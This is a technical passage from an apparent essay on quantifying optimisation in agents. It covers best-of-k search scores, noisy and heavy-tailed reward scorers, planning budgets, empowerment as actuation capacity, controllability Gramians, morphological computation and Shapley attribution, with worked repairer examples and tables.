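The lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at a constant rate have the same distribution, so the best of $k$ candidates corresponds to the last of $k$ bulbs to fail. If each bulb lasts 1 unit of time on average, the first failure among $k$ bulbs comes after an average of $1/k$. The next takes another $1/(k-1)$, and so on, until the last bulb burns alone for an average of 1. The average score is therefore

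$$H_k = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1k \ \text{ nats} = \frac{H_k}{\ln 2}\ \text{ bits}.$$

| Candidates | Yudkowsky's score (bits) | After subtracting the default's score | KL divergence from the default (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.23 | 2.78 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 7.48 | 6.04 | 5.22 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 | 9.36 | 8.52 |

A planner with one candidate does no search and takes what the default offers, so the 1.44 bits in the first row are the score without search. Beyond the first few candidates, doubling their number adds about 1 bit, so ten more bits require about a thousand times as many candidates.

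The last column uses the standard formula from work on language models. A single random candidate is equally likely to be at any percentile $u$, whereas the best of $k$ has density $ku^{k-1}$, so

$$D = \int_0^1 ku^{k-1}\ln\!\big(ku^{k-1}\big)\,du = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}\ \text{ nats}.$$

This formula gives zero for one candidate, as a measure of search should. It is also close to the least-disturbance score in simple cases. For example, if a candidate's utility is its percentile, both are 2.02 bits for the best of ten. Reversing the order of the distributions changes the result greatly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), which also uses exponential variables to study the best of several samples, gives $k - 1 - \ln k$ nats for the reverse order. For 100 candidates, that is 136 bits instead of 5.22.

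*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the standard formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed 1 bit however many samples the planner draws, but the formula grows without limit. The same problem arises when a repairer draws ten repairs at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the right one if it comes up. She succeeds 74% of the time, which is 1.43 bits from the default, while the formula gives 2.02. More draws can't take her past 3 bits. The formula is accurate when the planner is unlikely to draw the same outcome twice, which is often true of long texts but not of short lists of options.

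A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that Yudkowsky's score does not include the number of trials. For a planner that samples candidates and selects one, the table converts the number of candidates into a score. It can also be used in reverse to estimate the number of candidates. If a system's choice is at the 99th percentile, the number of candidates that makes this result most likely is about 100.

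The equivalent number of candidates measures how much blind sampling a planner has saved, which may be far more than the number of candidates it considered or the work it did. Another reader imagined having to output 10 million bits with no two adjacent bits the same. Only two sequences qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Random sampling would almost certainly never find one, but a program of a few lines can write one immediately. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be hard for anyone who could only try random sequences and learn whether each one passed.

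### Noisy scores

So far the scorer has been perfect. Now suppose that scores and true values are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. A candidate with score $s$ then has an expected true value of $\rho s$. The planner still picks the highest score, so its expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\, m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ standard normal variables. For 100 candidates $m_k$ is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 therefore gains only about 1.25 standard deviations instead of 2.5. A perfect scorer would gain as much from six candidates.

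This lets us compare improvements in planning with improvements in evaluation. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.93 standard deviations. Keeping 100 candidates and improving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.77 has the same effect. Which is easier depends on the system, but a tester who varied only the number of candidates would miss the gain from better evaluation.

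Noise in the scores lowers the least-disturbance measure but does not affect the KL formula. Under the KL formula, picking the best of 100 moves the distribution of choices 5.22 bits from the default whether or not the scores mean anything, provided the scorer always gives the same candidate the same score. The least-disturbance measure depends on how much the average value rises. For normally distributed values, the smallest change that raises the average by $g$ standard deviations is a shift of the whole distribution, which scores $g^2/2$ nats. Halving the correlation between scores and values halves the gain from 2.5 to 1.25, which reduces the score by three quarters, from 4.54 bits to 1.13, although the planner does the same amount of searching.

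### Errors with heavy tails

With jointly normal scores, adding candidates always helps, though each additional candidate helps less. Adding candidates may not always help when large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose half of all candidates are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. The score is the true value plus a random error. A candidate that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5, so its chance of being good depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4.

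With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 5 is 90 times less likely than an error of 4, so the candidate is almost certainly good. Higher scores are even more reliable. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor per unit (here $e$), the odds that the candidate is good are always 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and a higher score doesn't increase them. If the density falls with the cube of the error, the chance is 66% at a score of 5 but only 51% at a score of 100. The highest scores are then almost no evidence that a candidate is good, and a planner that searches long enough to find them does no better than picking at random.

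*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same three patterns hold whenever true values are bounded and the errors are independent of them. As the number of candidates grows, the average result approaches the best possible value with normal errors, plateaus with Laplace errors, and returns to the average of a random candidate with heavier-tailed errors. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, performance rose and then fell in all 24 settings with the heaviest tails. In some settings with moderately heavy tails, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A rising curve is therefore no evidence about performance with more candidates than were tested.

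Normal errors can also do harm if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. Yano and colleagues analyse the case where both groups have normally distributed scores. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the averages matter most, so selection helps. With many candidates the highest score usually comes from the group with the wider spread, which is the wrong answers. The two groups' top scores draw level at roughly

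$$k^* = e^{d^2/(2w^2)}$$

candidates, where $d$ is the amount by which correct answers outscore wrong ones on average, and $w$ is the amount by which the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores exceeds that of correct answers' scores. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, this happens at about 23 candidates. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it takes about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore change the recommended budget by a factor of thousands.

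The usual measure of a scorer is how often it ranks a better candidate above a worse one. This averages over all candidates, but a planner that searches many of them uses only the top of the ranking. The highest-scoring of 64 randomly drawn candidates falls in the top 1% of the scorer's ranking about half the time. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet more search made the results worse.

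They propose plotting the average true value $V(u)$ of candidates at each percentile $u$ of the score. The expected result with $k$ candidates is then

$$\int_0^1 V(u)\,k u^{k-1}\,du.$$

More search can do harm only if this curve turns down somewhere. A tester who knows the true values of one pool of candidates can calculate the result for every budget up to the size of the pool, without running the planner again. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so their scale makes no difference.

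Gui and colleagues applied this to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In only 6 of the 65 combinations were the answers with scores in the top eighth worse than average, and all six were on the same code-generation test. One of these models did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. With another, selection made results worse from the second candidate onwards, by 16.5 points in total. On these real data, the usual ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as the new measure, so checking it would have revealed most of them.

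The assumption that true values are bounded matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for true values that can also be extreme, and concludes that search remains useful if they have heavier tails than the errors. An exceptional score is then more likely to come from an exceptional candidate than from a large error. This might be so when a planner is looking for a rare breakthrough, but not when it is looking for a machine that either runs or doesn't, where no true value can be extreme.

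### The price of deliberation

Planning takes time and effort, so a system may do better to stop before it finds the best action. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun proposed a formula for this trade-off, which *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) presents as a general account of agents with limited resources. The agent has a prior policy $P_0$, which is how it would act without deliberating, and chooses the policy $P$ that maximises

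$$\mathbb{E}_P[u] - c\,D(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

The first term is expected utility, and $c$ is the price of each nat of divergence from the prior. In Ortega (2010), *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, the motivation is that finding the action with the highest expected utility can be prohibitively expensive. The best compromise is

$$P(a) \propto P_0(a)\,e^{u(a)/c}.$$

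This has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser with optimising power $1/c$, so a larger penalty $c$ on deliberation keeps the agent closer to its prior.

Suppose the repairer knows the fault but not which repair fits it. Her prior is to pick at random, and a running machine is worth $800. If each bit of divergence costs $285, then under the formula she does best to deliberate just enough to succeed half the time. That gains $300 over picking at random and costs $170. Succeeding every time would gain $700 but cost $855, so she would be better off picking at random.

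Whether the divergence measures planning effort depends on how the system plans. The two are directly related when the system draws candidates from its prior and must choose one of them. Such a planner needs at least $2^D$ draws on average to reach a policy that is $D$ bits from the prior, because $n$ draws on average can make no option more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the prior. A divergence of 10 bits therefore takes at least 1,024 draws, and 20 bits takes more than a million. Because the required draws grow exponentially with the divergence, a fixed amount of effort per bit is a poor description even for this planner.

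The connection between divergence and effort breaks down when the system can construct an answer, as with the 10 million alternating bits, where a tiny effort produces an enormous divergence. Effort can also produce no divergence. A chess player may think for an hour and then play the move that first occurred to her, and if she does this in every position, the divergence from her prior is zero. Years of practice may also make an expert's prior so good that deliberation can add little divergence.

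The choice of prior also affects whether the divergence measures planning. If $P_0$ is how often the system takes each action overall, the average divergence is $I(X;A)$, which measures how much its actions depend on the state. A repair box with hard-wired responses scores 3 bits on this measure without deliberating. To measure planning, the tester should set $P_0$ to what the system would do in the same state with no time to think. The tester can estimate this by forcing immediate choices, then compare them with the choices the system makes when it has more time. The divergence then shows only how much thinking changed the choices, so the tester has to measure separately whether they improved.

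Ortega and Braun did not claim that divergence is the same as computation, and they left its relation to computing time and memory for future work. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes two interpretations of the divergence. It can be a generic stand-in for the resources used to process information, or it can represent a physical limit on how much information reaches the part of the system that acts. Under the second interpretation, the divergence has a clear meaning in bits, but it describes a channel and does not measure how many options the system compared.

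### Direct and amortised optimisation

A system that performs well without much apparent planning may be relying on what it learned earlier. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. A direct optimiser searches when it faces the problem, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves and compares the resulting positions. An amortised optimiser uses a mapping from problems to answers that it learned beforehand, so it needs only one pass through that mapping. The term "amortised" comes from accounting and is used here because learning takes a lot of computation, but the learned mapping can be used many times.

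With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem it is given. More computation in training brings an amortised optimiser closer to the best prediction its data allow, but that prediction may still fall short of the best solution if no training example was close to that solution. In principle, a chess program that searches needs only the rules, while one that relies on a learned mapping must be trained on a great many games.

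Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program, uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to score positions, so it does not have to search every line to the end. The post argues that people also combine them, acting mostly from habit but planning when a task is new and they have the energy to concentrate.

A single performance score can't distinguish these, but varying the search budget often can. Suppose one repairer checks candidate repairs against a reliable manual and another relies on experience. The first has time to check four of the eight candidates, so she succeeds half the time. The second recognises the right repair half the time, so their scores are equal. With twice as much time, the first repairer always succeeds, and with half as much she succeeds one time in four. The second succeeds half the time in both cases.

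A hybrid's result at the smallest budget shows what the learned mapping achieves alone, and the improvement at larger budgets shows what search adds. Suppose a third repairer first tries to recognise the fault, then checks other repairs in the manual. She succeeds half the time with one candidate, 71% of the time with four and always with eight.

The test works only if the tester changes the budget and nothing else. The problems must also leave room for improvement, because a direct optimiser that has already found the best answer will show a flat curve. A planner whose scorer can't tell good candidates from bad ones will also show a flat curve. If the system uses a fixed amount of computation per answer, the tester may be unable to vary the budget from outside, even if the system searches within that computation. Researchers have given Sokoban-playing networks extra steps before their first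 move to test whether they can use the extra computation without an explicit search program.

A reader of *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the post, remarked that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The definitions overlap, since both require a search for options that score well on an objective. However, the original post leaves open whether a direct optimiser can appear inside an amortised one. Beren thought that networks with a fixed number of steps and no loops would struggle to run a powerful search in a single pass, but might do so over several passes by writing intermediate results into their own output. The budget test can reveal this multi-pass search if the tester limits how much the system may write before it answers.

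### When more planning makes results worse

Budget curves can also slope downwards. *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, October 2026) tested this with a simulated task where a pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position. The planner used a learned world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions. It started from an initial plan and repeatedly adjusted the actions to reduce a predicted cost, the distance between the predicted final scene and an image of the goal.

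Chen replayed the same first ten commands in each case and varied only the number of updates for the next planning decision, which was 4, 8 or 12. Every later decision got 8 updates. Comparing whole runs with different budgets would have been misleading, because the runs would soon have reached different situations. Eight scenes and two related world models gave 16 matched contexts.

| Updates at the tested decision | Successes out of 16 |
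|---|---|
| 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 |

The extra updates did not make any failing task succeed, and they turned two successes into failures. Both failures occurred in the same scene, one with each world model. With the first model, four updates gave a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the task succeeded at command 25. Eight or twelve updates reduced the predicted cost to 10.3, but the task did not succeed within the limit of 50 commands. With the second model, increasing the updates from eight to twelve reduced the predicted cost from 21.7 to 7.5, but the task then failed. In both cases, the planner found plans with lower predicted costs, but those plans did not produce better results.

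This is weak evidence about how often extra planning does harm. Seven of the eight scenes showed no change, and the two failures in the remaining scene are not independent. Chen acknowledges this and does not claim to know the cause. The world model may have made wrong predictions, its cost function may have been a poor measure of distance from the goal, or later decisions may have undermined a good plan.

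A larger study from the same month suggests that the scene was not an exception. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest adequate search budget for each of 16 combinations of planner and task, then tested each budget on new episodes. On average, the reduced budgets were 30% of the full ones. In 14 of the 16, success was no more than 2 percentage points below that of full planning. The budget needed ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full one, so no single reduction would have suited every combination.

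In one combination, cutting the INTACT planner's search budget to 3.3% of the original raised its success rate from 85% to 100% over 100 episodes. The planner succeeded in every episode with the smaller budget, so the results differed only where it had failed with the larger one, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. INTACT starts from actions suggested by a learned mapping, and long searches may have led it away from good suggestions towards plans that the world model wrongly scored as better. But another planner's success rate fell from 95% to 89% when Li and colleagues cut its budget to 27%.

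The number of plans a system considers is an even poorer guide when comparing different planners. On 16 other scenes, Chen ran four controllers with the same world model. The one that scored the most candidate plans, 73,177, solved 2 scenes. LePlanner, a learned controller that refines its own proposals a few times, scored 216 plans and solved all 16 scenes. The controllers differed in training, objectives and search, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference in results.

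A tester could check whether the world model causes the decline by repeating the budget test with the real simulator as the scorer. If more search then improves the results, the planner works and the problem is in its evaluation. If the results still get worse, the cause must be something else, perhaps the objective the planner is minimising or the decisions that follow. Using the simulator takes far more computation than using a learned model, but the test only has to be repeated on the problems where the curve turns down.

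## Measuring actuation

A repairer can choose the right repair and still leave the machine broken because her tool slips. To measure actuation alone, we ignore how a system picks its actions and ask how reliably different actions lead to different results.

The usual measure is empowerment, the channel capacity from a system's actions to its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005). If $A$ is a sequence of actions and $S$ is the sensor reading after the last of them, empowerment is

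$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing the actions, so it doesn't depend on how the system usually behaves. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this potential empowerment, and contrasts it with effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular way of acting produces. Even with good tools, a repairer who always uses repair 1 has no effective empowerment.

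### A tool that slips

Suppose the repairer's tool slips to one of the other seven repairs 10% of the time, each equally often, and an observer records which repair the machine received. All eight repairs behave alike, so she gets the most information through by choosing them equally often. The capacity then has the same form as the least information needed for a given success rate, here 90%:

$$3 - h(0.1) - 0.1\log_2 7 \approx 2.25 \text{ bits}.$$

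One slip in ten reduces the capacity by a quarter. The reduction depends on the pattern of slips as well as their rate. If every slip produces the next repair round the circle, the capacity is 2.53 bits. If the tool visibly fails to engage instead, the capacity is 2.70 bits. The repairer gets her intended repair 90% of the time in all three cases.

Where outcomes are certain, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different results the system can bring about. For noisy actions that don't behave alike, Klyubin and colleagues point to an iterative algorithm by Blahut. It starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly applies

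$$p_{t+1}(a) \propto p_t(a)\,2^{D(P(s\mid a)\,\|\,P_t(s))},$$

which favours actions whose results stand out from the average. Suppose two buttons reliably turn a lamp red or green, and a third does either at random. Using all three equally gives 0.67 bits. The first round of the algorithm cuts the third button's share from 1/3 to 1/5 and the second cuts it to 1/9, which raises the information to 0.80 and then 0.89 bits. The limit is 1 bit, with the third button unused.

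Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only the effects that the agent's own sensor registers, so the score partly measures the sensor. For example, turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as the same result if the agent sees only the page, but as two results if she also feels her hands. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic system, empowerment over observations can't exceed empowerment over states, and that the two are equal only if the sensor can distinguish the states the agent would use. If the repairer with the slipping tool knows the fault but can see only whether the machine runs, her empowerment is 0.71 bits instead of 2.25. A tester who wants to measure the tool should therefore record its effects with a separate instrument.

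### Influence that serves no goal

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has available, whatever its goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where this is badly misleading. A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot decides which controls respond to her. In one setting, she has a board of seven switches but can't move towards any goal. At each step she can flip a switch or do nothing, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. In the other setting, the switches are frozen and she can reach any of the four goals, but only 13 histories are possible, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the first setting, where she can't reach her goal.

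Capacity also doesn't depend on which action produces which result. A tool that always makes the repair one place round the circle from the one chosen still has the full 3 bits, but a repairer who doesn't know about the shift will never fix anything. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that achieves a person's chosen goal 90% of the time, then swap its two goals. The outcome still carries 0.9 bits about what she wanted after the swap, but her success rate falls from 90% to zero.

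A high rate of reaching commanded goals does imply high empowerment, because the outcome must then carry information about the goal, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this information can't exceed empowerment. Even in random simulated environments without useless switches or swapped goals, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state where outcomes carried the most information about the goal in only 57.8% of cases.

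Empowerment is a better measure of actuation when the goal is not yet known. Ji and colleagues assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with a variance equal to the number of states. An agent that learns the rewards and then picks the best of its practised behaviours can expect at least about half a unit of reward per nat of effective empowerment. The guarantee fails when rewards vary mainly in ways the agent can't influence. It also fails in continuous spaces, where many distinguishable results can have nearly the same value. A tool that can place a part at any of a million points within one millimetre has almost 20 bits of empowerment, but it is useless for moving the part across the room.

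### Bits lost on the way to the outcome

An action often passes through several steps before it affects the world. Suppose the repairer calls out the number of a repair to an assistant, who mishears it 10% of the time and then uses the slipping tool. The assistant hears correctly and the tool doesn't slip 81% of the time. In rare cases a slip cancels out a mishearing, so the machine gets the intended repair 81.1% of the time. The capacity falls from 2.25 bits to 1.77.

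| Links, each with a 10% slip rate | Intended repair reaches the machine | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3 |
| 1 | 90% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 81.1% | 1.77 |
| 3 | 73.3% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 38.5% | 0.31 |

Wentworth proved a general result of this kind, that bits of optimisation can only be lost over a distance. Let $M_0$ be the system's actions and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the successive things they affect, ending with the outcome. Let $P$ be the probability distribution when the system acts and $Q$ the distribution under a reference, such as random action. The number of bits of optimisation at stage $i$ is the KL divergence $D(P(M_i)\,\|\,Q(M_i))$.

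The proof calculates the divergence for two neighbouring stages together in two ways. Starting from the earlier stage, it is

$$D(P(M_i)\,\|\,Q(M_i)) + 0.$$

The second term is zero because the link from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ works in the same way under $P$ and $Q$, so once $M_i$ is known, the next stage adds no further difference. Starting from the later stage, the same quantity is

$$D(P(M_{i+1})\,\|\,Q(M_{i+1})) + \text{the average divergence that remains in } M_i \text{ once } M_{i+1} \text{ is known}.$$

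A divergence is never negative, so

$$D(P(M_{i+1})\,\|\,Q(M_{i+1})) \le D(P(M_i)\,\|\,Q(M_i)).$$

This is the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, which the argument about shuffled job cards also used. If a repairer always chooses correctly, her choices diverge from random choice by 3 bits. The divergence falls to 2.25 bits after one link and 1.77 after two, which equal the capacities because the slips are symmetric. The outcome's least-disturbance score can't exceed the outcome's divergence from the default, so it can't exceed the divergence of the actions either.

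Each stage must depend on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. If the assistant can also read the job card, he can correct a number he misheard, so more bits may reach the machine than came through the call. The links must also be the same under $P$ and $Q$. This condition fails if the assistant takes more care when the repairer is in charge than when someone is rolling a die.

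The limit also depends on the reference. Someone who plays a video game for an hour with 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second makes 36 million binary choices, so any outcome she can guarantee must have a probability of at least $2^{-36{,}000{,}000}$ under random key presses. If the reference is instead a player who never presses a key, the divergence is infinite, as with the absent repairer, and the theorem sets no limit.

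The theorem also doesn't limit how large the consequences are. A reader of the proof imagined sending a few lines of code that start a superintelligent program, which then transforms the world. This counts as little optimisation by the sender, because random typing has a relatively high chance of producing the same lines. Wentworth agreed, but pointed out that choosing the program's target would take more bits.

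### Continuous systems and the controllability Gramian

A continuous actuator has infinitely many settings and would have infinite capacity without noise, so its capacity depends on the noise and on a limit to the input's power. *C-STEP* (2026) adds a small fixed noise to a deterministic system and shows that changing the noise level shifts the capacity of every state by the same amount. States can therefore be compared, but the number of bits for any one state depends partly on the noise level the tester chooses.

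Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, worked out the capacity for linear systems. The state changes according to $\dot x = \mathsf{A}x + \mathsf{B}u$ plus noise, where $u$ is the input, $\mathsf{A}$ describes how the system moves by itself and $\mathsf{B}$ describes how the input enters. The calculation uses the controllability Gramian, a matrix describing how far inputs can move the state in a time $T$:

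$$W = \int_0^T e^{\mathsf{A}t}\,\mathsf{B}\mathsf{B}^{\top} e^{\mathsf{A}^{\top}t}\,dt.$$

The states reachable from rest with one unit of input energy form an ellipsoid. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of $W$, and moving the state one unit along an axis with eigenvalue $w_i$ takes energy $1/w_i$. Control engineers often summarise these energies with the trace of $W^{-1}$. *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics* (2014) explains that this trace is proportional to the average energy needed to move the state around.

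For one actuator and noise of variance $N$ in every direction, the capacity is

$$\max_{P_1+P_2+\dots=P}\ \tfrac12\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{w_iP_i}{N}\right) \text{ bits},$$

where $P$ is the total energy and $P_i$ is the share spent on direction $i$. The best split gives more to the easy directions and may give nothing to the hard ones. Engineers call this water-filling. Suppose there are two directions with eigenvalues 4 and 1, and $N=1$. With 3 units of energy, the best split is 1.875 and 1.125, for a capacity of 2.09 bits. With only half a unit, all of it should go to the easier direction, and the capacity is 0.79 bits.

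Waiting longer doesn't increase the capacity indefinitely. In a heated room that loses its warmth with a time constant of one hour, the last hour of heating accounts for 86% of the Gramian's eventual size and the last two hours for 98%, because most of the heat added earlier has leaked away. Tiomkin and colleagues found that the capacity also stays finite in systems that amplify every disturbance, because they amplify the noise along with the input.

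For nonlinear systems, *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) approximates the motion as linear near the path the system would follow without input. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a similar method, with noise added to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. The approximation requires weak inputs. It gives a high capacity wherever the effects of small pushes grow, such as near the top of a pendulum's swing. A controller that sought high capacity balanced a pendulum upright without any reward for doing so.

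In *Control Capacity*, Ranade and Sahai (2017) use the term differently, to mean the rate at which a controller with an unreliable actuator can remove uncertainty. If a deviation doubles at every step, the controller must remove more than 1 bit per step to keep it in check. If the actuator's strength is off by up to 10% either way, an attempt to cancel the deviation leaves at most a tenth of it. This removes at least $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so the actuator is good enough. This figure is more useful for tasks that consist of holding something steady, because it both measures the actuator and shows whether it is good enough for the task.

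### Morphological computation

An actuator may need to do very little because the body or the environment does part of the work, which researchers call morphological computation. The standard example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope with no motor or controller. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, propose two ways to measure it. Let $W$ now be the state of the world, including the body, before an action $A$, and let $W'$ be the state afterwards. One measure starts from full credit for the world and subtracts the influence of the action. The other starts from zero and adds the influence of the previous state:

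$$1-\frac{I(W';A\mid W)}{\log_2 n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{I(W';W\mid A)}{\log_2 n},$$

where $n$ is the number of possible states. The first is closely related to empowerment, which is the largest value that $I(W';A\mid W)$ can take from a given state.

The two measures can give opposite answers. In the hard-wired repair box, the action adds no information about the result once the fault is known, so the first measure attributes the result entirely to the world. The fault also adds nothing once the action is known, so the second measure attributes none of the result to the world. Zahedi and Ay found the same conflict in a simulated pendulum that a controller kept rotating. When the controller used a noiseless sensor and corrected the speed at every step, versions of the two measures based on sensor readings gave 0.96 and 0.01. When it tolerated larger errors and soon stopped acting,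 they gave 0.99 and 0.54, so the first measure barely distinguished constant control from none. Zahedi and Ay suggest treating a large disagreement as a sign that the action is a fixed function of the state, in which case observation alone can't separate the action's effect from the state's.

In *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, Langer and Ay (2021) used the second kind of measure on simulated agents that had to avoid the walls of a racetrack. They changed the agents' bodies by lengthening their two wall sensors, which increased morphological computation and reduced integrated information, a measure of how strongly the parts of the controller depend on one another. The same trend appeared in agents whose controllers weren't connected to their wheels, so it doesn't by itself show that the body had taken over work from the controller. Morphological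 computation also kept rising after the sensors became too long to be useful, so more of it didn't always mean better performance.

If a good body needs only a simple controller, simple controllers might be enough from the start. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, tested this with agents that had to learn to predict the effects of their own movements. "Complete" agents could combine information between the two nodes of their controller, but "split" agents could not. The success rate was the share of 20,000 steps that an agent spent free of the walls.

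| Agents | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete, learning to predict | 15.21% |
| Split, learning to predict | 8.01% |
| Moving at random | 7.95% |
| Complete, given accurate predictions | 33.83% |
| Split, given accurate predictions | 33.69% |

The split agents learned almost nothing, but they did as well as the complete ones when the experimenters supplied the predictions. In the most successful third of the complete agents, integrated information rose over roughly the first 400 steps, then fell steeply. It stayed high in the others, which also had less morphological computation. Langer and Ay conclude that an agent needs a complex controller to learn to rely on its body, but that a simpler one is enough afterwards.

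The comparison between complete and split agents supports this better than the correlations do, because only the controller's wiring differed. Integration between the nodes is still not strictly needed, since 2.1% of split agents reached the level of the best third of complete ones. Their predictions combined more information from the controller and the actuators, so the complexity had moved elsewhere. The controllers had only two binary nodes and one task, so the result may not extend to larger systems. It matters for measurement because a controller that is simple after training may have depended on a more complex one during training.

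### Testing an actuator

To test an actuator, the tester should override the system's own choices:

1. Fix the starting state, the outcomes to record and the delay before recording them.
2. Choose actions at random, including doing nothing, and repeat each one many times.
3. Estimate the probability of each outcome for each action, and calculate the capacity.
4. Repeat from other starting states, because an actuator that works in one may be useless in another.
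5. Ask the system to bring about particular outcomes, and compare its success rate with chance.

The last step detects swapped controls and influence over irrelevant things, which the tester can't detect from the capacity alone. The tester should also exclude actions that the system wouldn't have the resources to take in actual use. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does this by calculating empowerment only over action sequences that fit the agent's starting budget.

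Random choice guards against crediting the actuator with changes the environment would have caused anyway. If a timer switches on a heater at sunrise and the room then warms up, the records show a perfect match between heating and warming, even if the heater is unplugged and the sun provides all the heat. A real effect can also be absent from the records. A good thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees in all weathers, so its records show no relation between heating and temperature, even though the room would freeze without the heater. Switching the heater on and off at random measures its effect correctly in both cases.

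A success rate needs a similar correction, because some machines may recover by themselves. The share that recover when the repairer does nothing measures this effect. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* uses the best blind policy as its baseline. Comparing the repairer with that policy also removes the credit for any fixed action that works on most machines.

Small samples inflate the estimated capacity, as they do any estimate of mutual information. The search for the best mix of actions makes this worse because it gives more weight to actions that looked distinctive by chance. Sequences need far more data, since eight possible repairs give 512 sequences of three. Running the test with the actuator disconnected shows how many bits come from chance. Even for single repairs, 100 trials leave the capacity uncertain. If the repairer's tool slips in 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval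 for the slip rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts the capacity between 1.8 and 2.5 bits, assuming that the slips spread evenly over the other seven repairs.

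## Combining the component measurements

The components' scores don't in general add up to the score of the whole system, because what one part contributes depends on how well the others work.

Suppose a repairer has a sensor that shows the exact fault and a tool that always carries out the repair she chooses. A tester replaces only the sensor with one that reports a random fault, then only the tool with one that performs a random repair, then both.

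| Sensor | Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | 1 |
| random | works | 1/8 |
| works | random | 1/8 |
| random | random | 1/8 |

Together, the working sensor and tool raise the success rate by 7/8, and replacing either one with a random part eliminates the whole gain. If the tester scores each part by the loss its replacement causes, each scores 7/8, and the scores add up to twice the actual gain. If the tester instead starts with two random parts and installs the working ones in turn, the scores add up to the correct total, but whichever part is installed first scores 0 and the other scores 7/8.

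The interaction between two parts measures how far their gains are from adding up:

$$v_{\text{both}} - v_{\text{first only}} - v_{\text{second only}} + v_{\text{neither}},$$

where $v$ is the system's score when only the named parts work. It is zero when the gains add. Here it is 7/8, so the entire gain comes from having both parts. The interaction is negative when one part can do the other's job. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, active probing and targeted repair overlapped so much that their interaction was −23 percentage points. An interaction is harder to measure than a success rate, because it contains the sampling errors of four rates. With 30 trials for each rate, and assuming independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −54 to +8 points.

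### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to components, the tester considers every order in which the parts could be installed, records how much each part adds when its turn comes, and averages over the orders. For a system with a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the share of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big),$$

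where $S$ is a set of parts already installed. The repairer's sensor comes first in half of the orders and adds nothing, and comes second in the other half and adds 7/8. Its share is therefore 7/16, and so is the tool's.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the total gain. Interchangeable parts get equal shares. A part that never makes a difference gets nothing. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

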